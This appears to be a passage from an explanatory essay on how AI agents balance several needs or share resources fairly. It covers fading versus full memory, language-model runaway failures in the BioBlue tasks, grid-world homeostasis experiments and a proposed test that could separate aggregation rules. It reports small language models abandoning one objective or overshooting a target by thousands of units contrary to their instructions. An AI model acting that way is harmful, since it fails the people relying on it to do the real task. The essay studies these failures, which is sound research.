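*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) makes the most detailed case for fading memory. It begins with an example that shows why an agent needs some memory. In every round, one of two people, Alice and Bob, gets a cake and the other gets a donut. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5.

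| Allocation | Alice | Bob | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut to Alice, cake to Bob | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cake to Alice, donut to Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A rule that maximises the lower value in each round gives Alice the donut every time. Each round is as fair as possible by this standard, but Bob always gets less. After 100 rounds Alice has 50 and Bob has 30.

With full memory, the rule maximises the lower of their two totals instead. Alice then gets the donut in three of every five rounds and Bob in two, so after five rounds each has a total of 1.9. Bob's average rises from 0.3 to 0.38, and Alice's falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

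Fading memory keeps Bob from being neglected forever here only if it fades slowly enough. For Bob to get a donut, Alice's remembered lead must still be above 0.1 after the memory fades for that round. If she always gets the donut, her remembered lead approaches 0.2d/(1 − d), which is above 0.1 only if the decay factor d is above 1/3. With d = 0.3, Bob never gets a donut, even though past rounds still count.

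### Why full memory is hard to learn with

Kumar and Yeoh argue against full memory because it makes learning harder. If a party can receive up to u per step, its total after step t can be as high as (t + 1)u. If an agent stores each total to a fixed precision, the number of possible values per party grows over time, and the number of combinations is that number raised to the power of the number of parties. With u = 1 and a precision of 0.1, each party needs about 10,000 values after 1,000 steps, so two parties have about 100 million combinations.

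Under fading memory, the remembered total never exceeds u/(1 − d), because the weights 1, d, d² and so on add up to at most 1/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, the total stays at or below 10, so each party needs about 100 values and two parties have about 10,000 combinations, however long the run lasts.

Storing averages instead of totals doesn't avoid the problem. A running average stays bounded, but to update it correctly the agent must also count the steps, and that count grows forever. Each new step also has less weight in the average than the one before it had when it was added. In a fading average, the latest step always has a weight of at least 1 − d.

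Kumar and Yeoh then extend the result to any memory that updates by multiplying the old values by a fixed matrix and adding the new ones. Such a memory stays bounded for every bounded series of inputs only if the matrix makes old values fade, so no memory of this type can retain everything and still be guaranteed to stay bounded.

An agent can still have a full memory of neglect, because its own actions can keep that memory small. A robot that clears its remembered deficit at each service and goes for oil as soon as the deficit exceeds 12 only has to store values from 0 to 13. The differences that Alamdari and colleagues store can also stay small under a balanced policy. These numbers can still become large early in training, before the agent has learned to serve its needs.

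To test their argument, Kumar and Yeoh trained agents to share two items per step among ten recipients. Two recipients nearly always valued the items highly, so an agent rewarded only for total value would keep favouring them. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the change in a fairness measure and one tenth on the total value. This measure was either the lowest remembered total or the product of all ten remembered totals. Runs lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps, and training took a million steps in total. They repeated each setting ten times.

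| Memory | Result |
|---|---|
| None | High inequality in every setting |
| Full | Effective in runs of up to 500 steps; no better than no memory in runs of 10,000 |
| Fading (0.9, 0.99 or 0.999) | The agents could learn fair policies in long runs, but the best decay factor depended on the measure |

With a decay factor of 0.999, the agent did about as well as with full memory in runs of up to 1,000 steps, and better in longer ones. A factor of 0.9 was enough when fairness depended on the product of the totals, but the agent needed 0.99 when fairness depended on the lowest total, because that measure changes only when the worst-off recipient's total changes and so gives less feedback. Kumar and Yeoh found that 0.99 worked well for both measures.

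These results are good evidence that a standard learning algorithm performs poorly when its inputs keep growing. They are weaker evidence against full memory as an allocation rule, because a simple program that always gave the items to the two recipients with the lowest totals would need no training and would not have this problem in long runs. The experiment also did not test a memory that stores only differences.

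### Does full memory overcompensate?

Kumar and Yeoh also object that full memory can be unfair. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob then joins. Under full memory, Bob starts far behind and gets priority until he catches up, although nobody had neglected him. If Alice collected 0.5 per round while she was alone, Bob gets the donut for the next 17 rounds. With a decay factor of 0.9, he gets it for only seven.

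If a blocked path keeps a robot from its oil for 1,000 steps, its remembered oil deficit reaches 1,000. If each service then removes only 1 from this number, the robot will keep oiling joints that are already in perfect condition, perhaps while neglecting its battery. A need that no service can satisfy is worse, because its remembered deficit grows until it outweighs every other need. Letting remembered deficits fade over time limits the damage in both cases.

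A defender of full memory can reply that Bob's compensation ends after 17 rounds, whereas a memory that fades too fast can leave him with less forever. Kumar and Yeoh accept that full memory is especially relevant in areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where making up for past disparities is crucial. The designer can also correct what the memory counts without letting it fade. If Bob's total starts at the same level as Alice's when he joins, he has nothing to catch up on. If a full service clears the joints' remembered deficit, one trip is enough, even after 1,000 dry steps.

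## Experiments with agents that balance several needs

An agent can neglect a need because its rule for adding up drives favours neglect, or because it never learned to follow the rule. In the worked examples, the robot always found the best plan, so any neglect came from the rule. Real agents make mistakes, so an experiment is evidence about a rule only if it excludes failure to learn.

### Language models that fix on one objective

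*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple balancing tasks. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps. At every step the model received the current levels, a separate reward for each objective and the history of the run, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

In one task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, A and B, which started at 110 and 120. The larger a total already was, the less reward another unit earned, so the best plan was to keep the two about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did this instead:

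| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units for A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Units for B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total A | 123 | 128 | 134 | 141 | 149 | 158 | 167 | 176 | 186 | 1,076 |
| Total B | 137 | 142 | 146 | 149 | 151 | 152 | 153 | 154 | 154 | 154 |

A was behind at first, so giving A more made sense. By step 7 the totals were almost equal, but the model kept raising A's share, and B received nothing in the last 90 steps. GPT-4o mini similarly came to favor one total, B, in a run whose instructions said that balancing the totals was beneficial. It gave A 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units in the first six steps, and ended with A at 125 and B at 1,105.

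Pihlakas and Kuriakose told the models only to optimise for the best rewards and imposed no rule for adding them up over time. The neglect of B came from the models, because neither discounting nor averaging the rewards would have favoured it. By the paper's reward formula, the last 10 units for A earned about 0.9, while 10 units for B would have earned about 6.3. Serving B was therefore better at that step, and continuing until B caught up would also have given the highest total reward by every later step. It would have scored higher under any discount factor and under an average over the 100 steps. An average over an endless run would be the same either way, because the rewards shrink towards 0.

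Another task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. Random changes moved them by a few units per step, and the model could add to either level but not remove anything. Models usually failed by adding too much rather than too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to B at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and by step 99 it was adding 325. B ended 10,978 above its target, while A stayed close to its target. Less often, a model stopped correcting a level that had drifted, and in one run it stopped correcting both.

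The serve-the-highest rule could produce a runaway like this if the drive is unsigned, because each addition to B would raise B's drive and make B the next need to serve. But GPT-4o mini repeatedly topped up A when A was a few units short, even with B thousands of units above its target, whereas the rule would have served B.

The tables published in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* show selected runs and no overall scores, so readers can't tell from them how common these failures are. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the runs would hide the failures, because they begin at different steps and either objective can be the neglected one. They also report that some runs succeeded to the end, that the hint to balance helped considerably, and that a model that has collapsed usually does not recover.

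### Competing explanations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four hypotheses:

- The model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions.
- Under uncertainty, the model falls back on maximising without limit.
- Training rewarded the model for a plain sum of several objectives, which makes neglecting one of them acceptable.
- Long, repetitive runs shift the model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

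The logged runs fit the first hypothesis best. Their sequences are easy to continue, with A's share rising by one unit per step in the first example and falling by one in the second, and the runaway additions to B growing by five.

Each of the other three explanations is incomplete. A fallback to maximising would explain the overshoot, but both models mostly kept a single level near its target when they had only one to manage. A plain sum would make every split of 10 units equally good, so it would permit the frozen total, but it would give the models no reason to push a level thousands of units past its target. Gradual drift could explain failures that begin after 40 or 60 steps, but in the run with the hint the shift towards B began at step 2.

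A later revision of *BioBlue* also favours pattern repetition as the explanation, but leaves open why the models run away only when they have several objectives. A researcher could test the idea by deleting the history and checking whether the collapse disappears, since the current levels contain everything a model needs to choose well in these tasks. If the plain sum is the cause, the remedy would be to change the training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest rewards with diminishing returns for each objective, an idea close to soft maximin.

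Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. Three Laws, the group behind the study, listed no repeat of it with newer models among its posts up to July 2026. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes drift from the original objective as a known failure in long tasks, but it cites earlier work for this. An agent can also lose track of a task without neglecting one need in favour of another.

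### Food and drink in a grid world

Agents that learn by trial and error have done no better in a related test. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) introduces a set of small grid worlds, including one in which an agent must keep both its food and drink within a healthy range. Eating does not make up for thirst, and the agent incurs a penalty for too much or too little of either.

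Pihlakas writes that the agent must balance eating and drinking "during some time granularity", without saying how long that is. The length matters because an agent that eats for ten steps and then drinks for ten is balanced over every 20 steps but not over every five. In practice the penalties set the length, since a level can drift without penalty for as long as it stays inside the range.

Three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The test episodes that followed lasted 400 steps and used new layouts. GPT-4o mini had only one trial. The table gives the average scores, using the best of three network designs for each algorithm.

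| Agent | Food only | Food and drink |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −90.8 | −181.8 |
| DQN | −90.7 | −182.1 |
| PPO | −92.3 | −184.5 |
| A2C | −92.3 | −184.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | −92.8 | −185.5 |
| Handwritten rules | 8.2 | 16.1 |

When they had two needs to manage (right-hand column), the learning agents apparently failed at both rather than neglecting one for the sake of the other. Each score for two needs is about twice the score for one. An agent that managed food as well as the handwritten rules but abandoned drink would score about −85, and none of the learning agents came near that.

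The rule for adding up rewards is unlikely to have caused the learning agents' failure, since they also failed with food alone, where no other need competed. DQN could find food, scoring 19.9 in a version where more food was always better, the same as the handwritten rules. But it did not learn to keep a level within a range. A fixed layout helped only a little, raising the best learned score for food and drink to −169.6.

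### One learner or several

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) trained agents that kept several needs near their targets. Four resources lay in different corners of a grid, and each of the agent's four internal levels fell by 0.004 per step. A full level of 5 would run out in 1,250 steps, so a 30,000-step run was long enough to show whether an agent had abandoned a need.

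The experiments compared two designs. In the first, a single network learned from the fall in the agent's total drive. In the second, each of the four needs had its own network, which learned only from that need's drive. At every step these networks rated each possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest total rating. Both designs used a discount factor of 0.5 and had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

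The agent with four learners reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no random exploration, whereas the single learner did better the longer it explored at random. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner sees new places when the others pull the agent towards their own resources. In the later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), agents with several learners also coped better with more needs and with changing environments.

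Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, far above its target of 5, so that nothing the agent did could change it. The agent with four learners kept its other needs steady, while the agent with a single learner got worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

The formula for combining drives may account for much of this. The single learner's total drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. If one need is 1 unit short and the rest are on target, serving it lowers the drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. If the fourth need is also stuck 15 units too high, serving the same need lowers the drive from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The separate learner for the need that is 1 unit short still receives 1. A single learner rewarded with a plain sum of squares would also have kept its full reward, but the experiment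 did not include one. Both agents had the same discount factor, so the rule for adding up time steps can't explain the difference.

They chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it gave the single learner the smallest average deviation, even though a resource ten steps away then counts for only about a thousandth of its value. In theory, a discount factor close to 1 should suit a long-run average better, but it can lead to worse behaviour while an agent is still learning.

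Separate learners can also leave an agent stuck, because each one values a move as if it alone would choose all the later moves. Suppose four resources lie one step away in four directions, and each is worth 1 to its own learner. At γ = 0.5, the food learner values a step towards the food at 1, waiting at 0.5 and a step in any other direction at 0.25. The other learners do the same for their own resources. A step in any direction then has a total value of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, while waiting has a total of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the agent waits forever. Dulberg and colleagues' agent had no option to wait, and it did not get stuck.

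### Sensing the most pressing need

An agent has to know which need is most urgent before it can serve that need. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with limited sensing should concentrate on the need it believes is most pressing. Their agent moved around a grid of 36 cells with two food tiles and two water tiles. Its food and water levels started at 5 and fell by 1 per step, and it died if either reached 0. A third need, air, ran down while the agent stood on water, but a lack of air could not kill the agent. A fourth signal carried no information and served as a control.

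The agent received a noisy reading of each signal. Three versions of the agent divided the same total amount of sensing differently. The first spread it evenly, so every reading was correct 65% of the time. The second made the reading for the most pressing need correct 90% of the time, which lowered the other three readings to about 57%. The third gave the more accurate reading to the least pressing need.

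When the agent divided its sensing evenly among its needs, it survived to step 60 in 19.9% of episodes. Concentrating sensing on the most pressing need raised this to 41.4%. Concentrating it on the least pressing need was worse than dividing it evenly, so uneven sensing alone was not enough to help. A planner with a perfect model of the world survived only about 66% of the time. The results cover 11 layouts, with 32 random seeds per layout and 100 episodes per seed.

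Some of the deaths were due to the layout, not the agent's priorities. In the most spread-out layouts, one resource was six steps from the start, but the agent could last only five steps without it. Every agent scored zero there because none could reach the resource in time, just as some sets of servicing periods have no schedule that meets them all.

The method resembles the serve-the-highest rule, but it uses the ranking of needs to guide sensing rather than action, which makes a mistake less dangerous. If a faulty signal always seemed the most pressing, the agent would still read its other needs correctly more than half the time, whereas a robot that serves only the highest drive might never attend to them.

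This experiment can't show permanent neglect in a living agent, because an agent dies after five steps without food or water. It also provides little evidence about rules for adding up drives over time, since all three versions planned three steps ahead. Grimbly and colleagues tried a fourth step on one layout where the evenly sensing agent kept dying. With the extra step, the agent survived when it had a perfect model of the world, but not when it had to learn the model. Those four-step trials used a single seed, so they only weakly suggest that the planning horizon mattered.

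### A test that could separate the rules

None of these studies compared discounting with a long-run average or a worst-case rule. Dulberg and colleagues tried a range of discount factors, but only to tune their single learner, and they reported one figure for all four needs combined, which does not show whether the agent neglected any of them. A suitable test would need cases where the rules lead to different actions, such as those below, which use the robot with dry joints. In each case, one service of the joints lasts forever and leaves the battery lower for a single step. The last column shows the minimax rule.

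| Penalty for dry joints | Price | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.99 | Average over 1,000 steps | Lowest peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 10 | Neglect | Serve | Serve | Neglect |
| Rises by 1 per step to 12 | 10 | Neglect | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| Always 1 | 200 | Neglect | Neglect | Serve | Neglect |
| Rises by 1 per step without limit | 10 | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve |

Each column has a different pattern, so an agent's choices in the four cases would show which of these rules it follows, if any. In the second row, relief from a penalty of 12 is worth only 8 at γ = 0.4, less than the penalty for serving the need, so discounting favors neglect. The minimax rule favors service because it lowers the peak from 12 to 10. In the third row, discounting at γ = 0.99 also favors neglect, because relief is worth 99 and service carries a penalty of 200. Averaging over 1,000 steps favors service,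 with an average penalty of about 0.2, compared with 1 under neglect.

The bottom row checks whether an agent has learned its rule. Servicing the joints is the best choice there under every rule, so an agent that still neglects them has not learned its rule, and its other choices are weak evidence of what the rule favors. The check must be repeated at each discount factor γ, because changing γ also changes how well an agent learns. The learning algorithm should be the same for every rule, which it was not in Mertens and colleagues' experiment.

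For an agent with a fixed, non-random policy and no memory, a short test can prove permanent neglect. Once the penalty has stopped changing, the robot is in the same situation at every step, so if it skips the service once, it will always skip it. Agents with memory need to be tested in long runs, preferably of several lengths, because a method that works in short runs can fail in longer ones, as full memory did for Kumar and Yeoh.

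The test also needs many repetitions. Pihlakas saw DQN agents that did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. At that rate, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will include no bad failure, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

With a language model, the researcher could state the rule in the instructions and then present the same need levels after a balanced history, a lopsided history and no history. A model that follows the rule would make the same choice each time. If its choice changes with the history, it is probably repeating a pattern.

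These four cases test only for abandonment. The researcher could test for growing gaps by making the service wear off and comparing the longest wait early in the run with the longest wait near the end. They could test for chronic shortfall by reusing the spray, which carries a penalty of 2, and the full service, which carries a further penalty of 8, and recording the deficit as well as the services. At γ = 0.9 the best plan stops after the spray, while at γ = 0.99 it includes both.
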